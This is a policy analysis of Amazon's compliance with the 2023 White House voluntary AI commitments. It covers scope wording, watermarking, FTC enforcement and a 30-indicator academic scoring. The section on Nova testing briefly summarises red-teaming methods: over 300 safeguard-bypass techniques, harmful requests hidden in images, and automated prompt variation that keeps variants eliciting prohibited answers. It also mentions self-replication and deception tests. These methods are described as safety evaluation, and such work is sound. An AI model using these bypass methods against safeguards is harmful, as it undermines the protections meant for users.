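# Amazon's 2023 White House AI commitments and how far it has kept them

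## What Amazon promised in July 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon and six other American technology companies made eight voluntary commitments on artificial intelligence to President Joe Biden's White House. The commitments concern generative AI, meaning models that learn from very large amounts of data and then produce text, images, sound or computer code. The companies agreed to test their models for dangers, share information on risks, protect the models from theft, mark AI-generated media and report publicly on what the models can and cannot do. The administration appointed nobody to check the results. How far Amazon has kept its commitments depends partly on how they are interpreted, because on some readings several of them barely applied to its own models.

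### The signing

The other signatories were Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Biden spoke for six minutes in the Roosevelt Room to an audience that included an executive from each company. Amazon's was Adam Selipsky, then chief executive of its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In the White House transcript, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" and promised that the companies would implement them immediately. He also said that managing the risks of AI would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight".

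At the time of the event, Amazon both developed its own AI models and offered customers models from other developers. In April 2023 AWS had announced Titan, Amazon's own family of models, and Bedrock, a service through which customers use models over the internet. Bedrock offered Titan alongside models from Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Stability AI. Amazon's submission for the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, which the document archive AGORA holds as *AI Safety Summit*, also listed models from Cohere and Meta. Some of these companies made the same promises as Amazon.

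On the day it signed, Amazon published a statement that listed all eight commitments and described them as "forward-looking" and in line with how the company already worked. Most of its examples were in place before the signing, so the commitments could not have caused them. These included filters in Titan against hate speech and violent content, a security scanner in its coding assistant CodeWhisperer, and AI Service Cards, which Amazon launched in 2022 as short public documents on the intended uses and limits of AWS's AI services.

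### The eight commitments

The full wording is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which groups the commitments under safety, security and trust.

The first is a promise of red-teaming: deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm, in order to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming is internal if a company's staff do it and external if independent experts do, and the companies promised both for every major public release of a model within scope. They also agreed to give significant attention to five risks:

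- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- help with finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including control of physical equipment
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal harms such as bias and discrimination

For example, a company might give biologists access to a model before launch and have them try to extract dangerous instructions from it. Under the same commitment, the company would research interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs) and resistance to misuse, and publish its red-teaming and safety procedures.

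On information sharing, the companies agreed to set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards. The White House's example of such a standard was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal standards agency NIST. The forum "can facilitate" sharing information on new capabilities and on attempts to get round safeguards, but no company promised to share any particular information. Five days after the signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced AI. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out at the time that Amazon was not a founding member.

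The third commitment covers the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and can do so without the developer's safeguards. The commitment applies only to proprietary, unreleased weights. Companies promised to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, to store the weights in a secure environment, and to run a programme for detecting employees or contractors who might steal or leak them. This insider threat programme is meant to match the protection each company gives its own most valuable trade secrets.

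The fourth commitment is meant to catch some of the flaws that red-teaming misses. Companies agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, either through contests and prizes or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security holes. These flaws include unsafe behaviour by the model as well as ordinary software bugs.

For AI-generated sound and pictures, the companies promised "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". A watermark is a signal hidden in the image, video or sound that a detector can find later. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to the file, of how it was made, usually in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The metadata can carry more detail, and anyone with the right software can read it, but it is lost when somebody takes a screenshot or a website strips it from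 the file. A watermark can survive both, though heavy editing may destroy it and a viewer needs access to the detector. The watermark or metadata should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. The companies also promised a tool for checking whether a given item came from their own system.

The fifth commitment has several gaps. It doesn't cover text, so Ee and O'Brien thought written disinformation would remain a concern. It also exempts the default voices of AI assistants, which is clearly useful to Amazon as the maker of Alexa. Finally, a company has to mark content only from AI systems it introduces after developing its watermarking system, and the commitment sets no deadline for developing one.

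Outsiders can check the sixth commitment, on public reporting, more directly than the others. For each significant new model within scope, companies agreed to publish a report covering their safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

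The last two commitments are much looser, and a company of Amazon's size would find it difficult to break either. In the seventh, companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing research on safety and privacy, and protecting children. In the eighth, they agree to support AI work on problems such as climate change, cancer detection and cyber threats. They also agree to support training for students and workers, and public education about the technology.

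### Which models count

A scope clause above the list limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave examples of what a new model had to surpass: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The Titan models of July 2023 were therefore outside the commitments limited by this clause. Titan was a slightly odd inclusion in a list of "currently released" models, since only a few preview customers had it in April and Amazon made the first Titan model generally available in September.

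The clause limits the more specific commitments, which cover red-teaming, model weights, outside reporting of flaws, marking AI-generated content and public reports. The vaguer promises on information sharing, societal research and addressing society's greatest challenges have no such limit. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, objected that existing systems were already doing harm, according to Help Net Security's *US companies commit to safe, transparent AI development*.

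Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and the wording changed. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies the model-specific promises to any generative model more powerful overall than the signatory's own "current most advanced model". The earlier wording compared new models with the best in the industry.

The September change in wording made little difference to OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was at the frontier, but for Amazon it could determine whether a model was covered. If Amazon released a text model that beat every earlier Titan but fell short of GPT-4, it would be committed to red-teaming the model and publishing a report on it only under the September wording.

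Something close to this happened in May 2024, when Amazon released Titan Text Premier. In Amazon's own comparison, reposted by Publicnow (2024), the model scored 70.4% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, and 71.8% for Google's Gemini Pro 1.0. A model level with GPT-3.5 was not beyond the frontier of July 2023, but the September wording would cover it if it was Amazon's most powerful model to date.

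The word "current" is also ambiguous in both versions, because it could refer to the day of signing or to the day a new model comes out. Amazon's statement of 21 July suggests the day of signing, because it described the commitments as covering future models more powerful than "any currently released" ones. The table applies each reading to three hypothetical Amazon models.

| New Amazon model | July wording, frontier fixed at signing | July wording, frontier at release | September wording, Amazon's best at signing | September wording, Amazon's best at release |
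|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats Titan but not GPT-4; Amazon's best so far | Out | Out | In | In |
| Beats GPT-4 but not the newest rivals; Amazon's best so far | In | Out | In | In |
| Beats GPT-4 but not Amazon's own flagship | In | Out | In | Out |

If the frontier moves as new models are released, the July wording places no obligations on Amazon until it has the most powerful model in the world. The central promises would then not apply to any company behind the leaders. It is hard to believe the administration intended that, so reading the frontier as fixed is more natural. Neither version defines how to measure "overall more powerful", however, so whether a borderline model is covered is open to argument on any reading.

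It is unclear whether the September 2023 wording on scope replaced the July wording for Amazon. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, write that the White House "modified" the scope, which could suggest a single set of commitments with an updated clause. The White House presented the September promises as those of "these eight leading AI companies", which did not include Amazon (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). When Apple signed in July 2024, the White House referred to the voluntary commitments of 15 companies as one body, without mentioning scope (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). None of these sources shows Amazon or any other July signatory accepting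 the later wording. The July clause is therefore the only one Amazon demonstrably agreed to. At most, the September clause is a fair test of what the administration had come to expect.

The September version was looser in some respects. Companies needed to attend to the listed red-teaming risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and red-teaming and information sharing became subject to privacy law and contracts. It also acknowledged that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. The July text has no such sentence and no separate duties for a company that hosts other firms' models, so it is unclear what Amazon owes, if anything, for those it sells on Bedrock. Wang and colleagues later recommended that governments write separate commitments for each layer of the supply chain.

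### What the text leaves out, and what the law might add

The companies were to begin immediately, but the July text sets no deadline for finishing anything and no level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. Ee and O'Brien noticed that companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect release decisions. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, found no common set of tests, no precise standard for watermarks and no rule on how often or in how much detail companies must report.

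The commitments also provide for no monitor and no penalty. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow ...* (2023), noted the lack of detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. It quoted James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, who said many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Wang and colleagues observe that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies did not promise to publish evidence of what they had done. Amazon could keep its promise on weight security without leaving any public evidence, or leave such evidence without keeping the promise. The text gives no test for when a company has done enough, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own, dividing the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators.

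The promises have no expiry date, but the companies intended them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Nobody defined "substantially", specified whether a state or foreign law would count, or said who would decide.

Breaking a voluntary promise may still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Days after the signing, lawyers asked whether breaking an AI pledge could count as deception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* concluded that failing to keep the commitments "could expose" the companies to FTC action.

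Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* went further and argued that the FTC can enforce the pledges and probably will. The precedents it cited come from privacy and advertising, such as the many cases the FTC has brought against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. Kelley Drye thought the promises to test models and to report their capabilities and limits were already specific enough for the FTC to act on. It conceded that many of the other promises are vague and that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements.

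Part of its argument applies to the scope clause. The FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on a reasonable consumer, and the administration's publicity was broader than the detailed text. In the fact sheet of 21 July, which AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit to testing "their AI systems before their release", and the passage doesn't mention frontier models. A consumer who read only that would expect Amazon to test all of its systems. But near the top of its own statement, Amazon limited the commitments to future, more powerful models, and it could cite this in its defense.

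The sanctions are also limited. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) explains that the FTC cannot itself impose fines under its Section 5 authority. It usually obtains a consent decree, a settlement that lets it monitor the company and seek fines for later violations. State consumer protection laws offer a second route, but they vary in strength.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems' behaviour against consumers' expectations. According to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*, the proposal, which was not final, confirms that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. The International Center for Law & Economics replied that liability ordinarily requires a material representation, omission or promise likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and doubted that the FTC had a workable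 basis for enforcing the statement. The dispute is about steering, but the same requirement would apply to the 2023 commitments. To win a deception case against Amazon over them, the FTC would have to show that a White House pledge was likely to matter to the people who use Amazon's AI.

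## Amazon's first steps and its own account of them, 2023 to January 2025

In November 2023, four months after the signing, Amazon previewed Titan Image Generator, a model that turns written descriptions into realistic pictures. The model added an invisible watermark to every picture by default. Vasi Philomin, the AWS vice-president in charge of generative AI, told The Verge that watermarking was among the promises Amazon had made at the White House, according to ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients*. Few of Amazon's other actions are so directly linked to the commitments, although the company might have added a watermark without them.

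### Marking images and checking them

In April 2024 AWS made the image model generally available and released a watermark detector in Bedrock. AWS (2024) suggested that news organisations and fraud teams might use the detector.

C2PA (2024) announced on 12 September that Amazon had joined its steering committee, whose members already included Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 20 September, AWS said in *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024) that it now also attached provenance metadata to Titan images by default, recording the model, the platform and the type of task. The commitment required only one of the two kinds of marking, so Amazon did more than it had promised for Titan's images.

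To look for the watermark, a user needs an AWS account. AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model*, a page of documentation, sets out the procedure:

1. Open the Bedrock console in one of the two American regions that offer the detector.
2. Under "Overview", choose the "Build and Test" tab, then find "Watermark detection" in the "Safeguards" section.
3. Upload a JPG or PNG file of up to 18 MB.
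4. Select "Analyze". The console displays either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark NOT detected".

Developers can run the same check from their own software through an API, which AWS released as a preview. The detector also gives a confidence level. Checking the metadata is simpler, because anyone can drag the picture onto a public website called Content Credentials Verify.

A negative result from the detector proves much less than a positive one. In AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator and watermark detection API are now available*, an employee tested a picture of a meerkat made with Stable Diffusion, another company's image model. The API returned "NOT_GENERATED", even though the picture was AI-generated. The result showed only that the detector had found no Titan watermark. The console's wording is more accurate on this point.

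A negative result also does not prove that an image came from somewhere other than Amazon. AWS warns that detection may be less accurate for modified images, and the metadata check fails if someone has removed the metadata. Philomin had told The Verge that the watermark "cannot be cropped or compressed out", a stronger claim than the documentation supports.

Titan can edit photographs that customers upload, so a detected watermark may mean that the model altered part of a real picture rather than generating the whole image. The task type in the metadata should help to distinguish the two cases, if the metadata is still there.

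A newspaper that receives a suspicious photograph could use Amazon's tool to show that it came from Amazon's generator, but not to show that it is genuine. This is partly a limit of the commitment, under which each company agreed only to provide a way to recognise its own content.

### Consortium, forum and child safety

Amazon also joined several outside bodies in 2024. The first, in February, was the consortium attached to the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body set up to test advanced AI models. Members work with NIST, the standards agency, on ways to measure whether AI is trustworthy. Amazon promised the institute $5 million in AWS computing credits. Amazon noted in its announcement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium, so joining did not subject Titan to government testing.

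In April Amazon adopted a set of child-safety principles drawn up with Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. Polgar (2024), in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*, named Amazon as one of ten companies in the initiative. The principles are meant to stop people from using generative AI to create and spread child sexual abuse material. According to Thorn (2025), the companies also agreed to keep publishing documentation. The principles made the seventh White House commitment somewhat more specific, since it mentions protecting children only in general terms.

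Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, ten months after Amazon signed the White House commitments. Joining met Amazon's promise to set up or join a forum on safety standards. It is harder to tell how much information Amazon has shared there. The forum called information-sharing central to its work but gave no example of anything Amazon had contributed.

To join, a company had to show that it was deploying frontier models or actively building toward them, and that it had a record of including safety measures in development. Amazon therefore persuaded its competitors that it was at least working toward frontier models, which makes it harder to argue that commitments about such models had little to do with the company.

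### The first Nova models

Amazon released its next family of models, Nova, at the end of 2024. It had three models that produce text (Micro, Lite and Pro), an image generator called Canvas and a video generator called Reel. AWS's *Nova Canvas* gives 3 December 2024 as the image model's launch date.

AWS (2024) announced AI Service Cards covering all five models that month. It also announced a new card for Titan Image Generator, which had been generally available since April. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas*, the card for that model, AWS revises its cards in response to customer feedback and as the service develops. A later reader may therefore not see what Amazon disclosed at launch.

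*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025), a technical report, gives a fuller account of the models' abilities and safety testing. Canvas images carry a watermark and C2PA metadata. Amazon put a watermark in every frame of Reel's videos and designed it to survive a common form of video compression, but mentioned no metadata for them. It also promised an API "soon after launch" that would let anyone detect the watermarks, and said the new detection system covered images and video. AWS's instructions for its detector include Canvas but not Reel. Reel's watermark satisfies the promise to mark content, but the companies had also promised a tool for detecting the mark.

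Whether the commitments covered these models depends on the scope clause. Canvas has a good case for inclusion because the July 2023 clause set the threshold at OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and Canvas did well against the newer DALL-E 3. In Amazon's blind comparisons, human raters preferred Canvas's images 54.5% of the time and DALL-E 3's 39.1% of the time. Nova Pro, the strongest of the text models, trailed the best of its rivals, scoring 85.9% on the MMLU knowledge test against 89.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the clause refers to the frontier at signing, the relevant comparison is with the original GPT-4, but the main results table has no score for that model.

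Amazon wrote that it used outside red-teamers "in accordance with our commitment to the US White House", rather than invoking the clause to avoid that commitment.

### Who tested Nova, and for what

Amazon's own analysts and subject specialists did part of the red-teaming. They developed more than 300 techniques for bypassing the models' safeguards and used them alone and in combination, in several languages. Some attacks hid harmful requests inside innocent-looking images. Amazon also automated part of the process. A language model wrote variations on prompts that people had flagged as risky, and the variations that drew a prohibited answer became the starting point for the next round.

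The report names four outside testers:

- **ActiveFence**, a content-safety company, wrote over 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories. Its work covered hate speech, extremism and political misinformation, as well as attempts to manipulate the model or extract sensitive information.
- **Deloitte** tested for help with biological weapons. Its team put 30 questions to the model, judged how accurate and useful the answers would be to someone planning harm, and then went back to the questions that had drawn "potentially concerning information".
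- **The Gomes Group** at Carnegie Mellon University tested knowledge of chemistry, using one set of 39 hazardous chemicals and another of 362 common ones. It also looked at whether someone could assemble a dangerous whole from separate steps, in scenarios about buying chemicals and mixing them remotely.
- **Nemesys Insights** covered radiological and nuclear risks. Eight experts in two teams spent six hours developing plans for two scenarios, one about a radioactive source and one about smuggling highly enriched uranium. Nemesys followed this with uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task.

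Amazon's programme on the weapons risks in the first commitment is serious, but its coverage of the other listed risks is thinner. Amazon says it did its cybersecurity red-teaming in-house, but it doesn't describe the tests. It also describes no test of whether a model could copy itself. It mentions a partnership with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but only as a way to "enrich" its objectives for controlling AI systems. It reports no METR evaluation of Nova.

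Amazon published almost none of the results. The same document gives the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and translation to a decimal place, often with margins of error. For safety, Amazon names three public benchmarks it used, covering bias, toxic text and unsafe requests involving images, but gives no scores for them. It also does not say how often the outside testers succeeded, which Nova models each of them tested, or whether any finding delayed a release. The phrase about Deloitte's follow-up suggests that at least some of the first answers were worrying, but it does not show how many or how bad they were.

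The companies had kept the right to withhold findings on dangerous capabilities. That could reasonably cover the biological and nuclear work, but much less plausibly a bias or toxicity score. The sixth commitment calls for a report on safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, but Amazon mostly reported its methods.

### Amazon's three accounts of its progress

Amazon described its record on three occasions before February 2025. In July 2024 it marked the commitments' first anniversary with two articles. AWS published Philomin's *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* (2024) on 10 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon updates its commitment to responsible use of generative AI* (2024). PYMNTS's *Amazon Calls for Development of Global Rules for Responsible AI* attributes the other article, a one-year statement, to David Zapolsky, Amazon's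 general counsel.

Philomin's update never mentions the White House, but its headings closely follow several of the commitments. It is the more informative of the two on testing, and reports that Titan Text had gone through several rounds of red-teaming on safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness. It doesn't mention weapons risks or outside testers, both of which the Nova report covered five months later. On the promise to address society's greatest challenges, it gives customers' projects as examples, such as a system for cutting energy use in buildings.

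Zapolsky's statement is largely an argument about policy. Amazon used it to call for internationally compatible rules that would not hold back innovation and to praise the White House commitments as a model. The statement's main evidence of progress is Titan's watermark, more than ten service cards, and totals such as over 500 "research papers, studies, and scientific blogs".

Amazon gave its third account in reply to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University. On 18 December 2024 the center asked Amazon for a written statement on its promises under the White House commitments and a 2024 accord on AI and elections. The center asked for "specific actions" and links to public evidence, and said a response to each numbered commitment would be helpful. Amazon missed the 16 January deadline, explained that several people had been unexpectedly absent, and replied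 on 28 January in an email from Ellen Schrantz.

Schrantz (2025) answered with a general four-paragraph statement that did not number the commitments, separate the two agreements, or include any links. The table shows it alongside the two earlier accounts.

| Commitment | Amazon's progress update, July 2024 | Amazon's one-year statement, July 2024 | Schrantz's email, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
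| Red-teaming | Several rounds on Titan Text | Nothing | In-house and outside testing of Nova; testers not named |
| Information sharing | Safety institute consortium, Frontier Model Forum | Safety institute consortium | Frontier Model Forum, Partnership on AI, a federal cybersecurity initiative |
| Security of model weights | Nothing | Nothing | Security of customers' data, but nothing on weights |
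| Outside reporting of flaws | Nothing | Nothing | Encourages researchers to report vulnerabilities; no scheme named |
| Marking AI content | Titan watermark and detector | Titan watermark | Nova watermarks, Canvas metadata |
| Public reporting | Service cards | Service cards | Nothing |
| Research on societal risks | Total of papers and studies | Total of papers and studies | Fairness and privacy listed as principles |
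| Society's greatest challenges | Customers' projects, free training | General hopes for medicine and farming | Nothing |

The email covers watermarking well and is reasonably specific about red-teaming, including that outside companies helped develop tests for deception by models. Its longest passage on security describes how customers can encrypt their data and connect privately to Amazon's models, but the third commitment is about stopping thieves and disloyal employees from taking the models themselves. The Nova report addresses model theft in only one clause, which says that access controls protect the weights.

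Amazon oddly left out the Nova service cards and technical report, both obvious evidence of public reporting. Google listed its actions under each numbered White House commitment. Some of its entries also missed the point, such as its answer on model weights, which was mostly about general security programmes. Amazon's format hid such gaps, but they are easy to see in Google's numbered list.

### What outside reviewers made of it

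In July 2024 journalists at two publications reviewed the signatories' first year. Heikkila (2024), in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, went through the commitments point by point for MIT Technology Review, relying partly on interviews with the companies. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, the review found some progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity, research on societal risks and watermarking, but more work to do on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report flaws. These findings cover the signatories as a group, but Amazon's two articles that month also didn't mention outside reporting of flaws.

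Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* drew on interviews with researchers and advocates and called adherence "patchy". It specifically criticized OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google. Amazon appears only in comments by Shannon Kellogg, a vice-president of public policy, who praised the commitments as a foundation for work with governments. So the article is not evidence for or against Amazon's compliance.

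One of its interviewees, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, which assesses AI companies' safety efforts, said the promise on outside reporting was so vague that a bug bounty excluding many problems with models would arguably satisfy it. Amazon's later email invites reports of "security vulnerabilities" but doesn't make clear whether a model's unsafe behaviour counts. Another interviewee, Grant Fergusson of the digital rights group EPIC, complained that the public didn't know what companies were testing for or what they found. The Nova report went a long way towards explaining what Amazon tested for, but not what it found.

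The Brennan Center published its review, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, on 13 February 2025. The center had asked about both agreements, but the review rates companies only on the elections accord, which Amazon and other technology companies had signed in Munich in February 2024. The researchers used replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, updates for the accord's website, and the emails. They gave each company the best rating it had earned from any of these sources. Amazon sent nothing for the website.

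In its detailed ratings, Brennan Center (2025) gave Amazon "commitment met" on five of the accord's eight promises, including those on marking content and assessing models. It rated cooperation across the industry as partially met because Amazon had listed memberships without saying what it did as a member. The same objection applies to Amazon's evidence on information sharing under the White House commitments. Brennan Center rated transparency to the public and public awareness as not met, and Amazon had addressed neither.

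These ratings measure how well Amazon described its work. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the researchers accepted companies' claims as truthful without checking them independently. A company could also be rated "not met" because it had provided no information, even if it had done the work.

Donald Trump's victory in the November 2024 election raised some doubt about whether the White House commitments would outlast Joe Biden's presidency. FedScoop then asked 16 signatories whether they would stick to them. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Kellogg replied that Amazon was "committed to continued collaboration with policymakers" and the AI community, but did not say whether Amazon would keep the commitments.

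Amazon had used similar wording in its statement on the day of the signing, when it declared itself "committed to continued collaboration with the White House, policymakers" and others, for the same stated purpose of advancing responsible and secure AI. Kellogg's version left out the White House. Little should be read into a recycled press line, and the January email was somewhat firmer. Eight days after Trump took office, Amazon told the Brennan Center that it continued to invest in AI safety and security "in line with those commitments".

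## The scoring of Amazon's record at the end of 2024

The most detailed assessment of Amazon's record gives the company 20 points out of 30. Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, compared what all 16 signatories had published by 31 December 2024 with each part of the 2023 commitments.

The scores measure disclosure. A company scores 1 on an indicator if the researchers found enough public evidence, from the company itself, that it had done what that part of the commitment asks, and 0 if they did not. Amazon may therefore have kept a promise for which it scored 0.

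### How the scoring worked

The 30 indicators take their wording from the commitments, with two to seven indicators for each commitment. The researchers also wrote criteria for passing each indicator and refined these criteria as they scored. Some of the criteria are much more specific than the White House text. For instance, the companies agreed only to "empowering trust and safety teams", but to pass that indicator a company must name its team and show that the team has the resources or authority to deal with risks.

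The researchers collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, policies and similar documents. They then searched Perplexity, an AI search engine, for every combination of company and indicator, and read the pages it returned. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They also excluded anything dated after the cut-off, such as Amazon's email to the Brennan Center, which came four weeks later, and *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025).

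Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the scorers assessed the company's flagship, which for Amazon was Nova, then four weeks old. They chose flagships partly because of the September 2023 wording on scope. Their scores do not show whether the July wording covers Nova.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four researchers discussed the rest until they agreed. The paper calls this "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. The final scores divide almost evenly between ones and zeros, so two people scoring at random in those proportions would agree about half the time. The 117 disagreements average about seven per company, so a gap of one or two points between companies, at 3.3 percentage points each, means little.

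### Amazon's result

| Commitment | Amazon's points | Amazon's score | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 1 of 3 | 33% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | 75% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 1 of 3 | 33% | 23% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 1 of 2 | 50% | 34% |
| Marking AI content | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | 86% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 75% | 55% |
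| Society's greatest challenges | 1 of 3 | 33% | 35% |
| **Total** | **20 of 30** | **66.7%** | **53.3%** |

The same paper also gives Amazon a score of 61%, the mean of its eight commitment scores. That method gives every commitment equal weight. The 66.7% figure gives every indicator equal weight, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts for more than three times as much as outside reporting of flaws, with two. This raises Amazon's score because it did well on public reporting. Neither method accounts for importance. In the 66.7% figure, a programme for catching insiders who steal model weights counts for as much as a list of a model's intended uses.

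Amazon scored slightly below the 69.0% mean for the first seven signatories, which was pulled down by Inflection's 36.7%. The other six, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74.4%. OpenAI led with 25 points, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Amazon and Meta tied for the lowest score of the six, but Amazon's mean score across the commitments was lower than Meta's 63%.

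The forum members outscored the other ten companies by an average of almost 34 percentage points. Their lead comes partly from the scoring, because Wang and colleagues treated membership as enough to earn two of the information-sharing points, but those two points are worth only 6.7 percentage points.

### The ten points Amazon missed

An appendix gives the reason for each of Amazon's scores. The table summarises the reasons for the ten zeros and also shows how many companies passed each indicator.

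| Missed indicator | Researchers' reason | Companies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| External red-teaming | No relevant evidence | 8 |
| Red-teaming for all the listed risks | Nothing on self-replication, or on the effects of system interaction and tool use | 2 |
| Sharing information with government | No relevant evidence | 2 |
| Insider threat detection | No evidence specific to Nova | 2 |
| Limiting access to model weights | No evidence that Amazon restricts access to staff who need it | 4 |
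| Bounties, contests or prizes | No relevant evidence | 4 |
| Results of adversarial testing | Amazon reported its methods but not the results | 5 |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | Amazon described staff training, but nothing about empowering a team | 2 |
| Research on society's greatest challenges | Amazon's examples were commercial services | 9 |
| Helping citizens understand AI | No relevant evidence | 0 |

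Six of the zeros reflect a lack of evidence. For the other four, Amazon had published something relevant, but the researchers judged it insufficient.

Amazon's membership in the US AI Safety Institute's consortium did not earn it the point for sharing information with government. The researchers looked for a lasting arrangement for sharing non-public information and found no sign that the consortium provided one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, because they had signed agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. The companies had committed only to "work toward" sharing information, so Amazon could miss this point without breaking its promise.

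Amazon's zero for helping citizens understand AI is even less informative about the company, because no company passed. The criteria require a sustained effort that covers the nature, capabilities, limitations and impact of AI. OpenAI failed even though it had launched a $2 million AI education fund with Microsoft, because the researchers thought the fund dealt only with capabilities.

The zero for bounties is hard to justify. The commitment lets a company either set up a new scheme or extend an existing bug bounty to AI, but Wang and colleagues turned these alternatives into two indicators. Amazon passed the second because its existing bug bounty programme accepts reports on generative AI. That was enough to meet the commitment as worded, provided the programme also rewards reports of unsafe behaviour by a model. A smaller problem is that the paper's evidence is a page about the programme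 that the researchers consulted in May 2025, which does not establish what the programme covered at the cut-off.

Amazon's score on society's greatest challenges is more debatable. The researchers reasonably decided that the customers' projects in Amazon's July 2024 update were commercial sales and not a proactive effort to support research. However, they gave Palantir the same point for a partnership in which an energy company uses Palantir's software, and it is not obvious how the two cases differ. They were also less strict about commercial products when scoring safety research. Amazon earned that point by developing tools for safeguards and safety evaluations, and the tools in its update include Guardrails, a Bedrock feature that lets customers filter harmful content.

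### Testing the score

The external red-teaming score is the most likely to need correction. The researchers gave Amazon 0 because they found "no relevant evidence". But when they explain the zero for adversarial testing, they write that Amazon reported using internal and external red-teaming, and they cite the Nova technical report. To pass, a company has to distinguish its external red-teaming from its internal work and describe what the external testers did. Amazon does both in the 2025 version of the Nova report, which names four outside testers. The researchers cite the 2024 version, which may have been less detailed, but by their own account it mentioned external red-teaming.

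Other companies passed this indicator on weak evidence. Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023. It would be odd to accept that and reject the four testers Amazon commissioned. Crediting Amazon raises its total to 21 of 30, or 70.0%, and puts it one point ahead of Meta.

The researchers gave Amazon the point for marking audio content because Nova did not produce audio at the time. They applied this rule to every company without the relevant kind of model, so Anthropic received all four points for marking content by default. Without the audio indicator, Amazon would score 19 of 29, or 65.5%. Amazon has since introduced Nova 2 Sonic, a speech-to-speech model, so it would now need evidence that it marks audio to earn the point.

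Amazon earned the other three points for marking content, but the researchers gave the one for a detection tool partly in advance, accepting Amazon's statement that an update for Nova was coming. A yes-or-no score can't show that a tool covers only some of a company's models.

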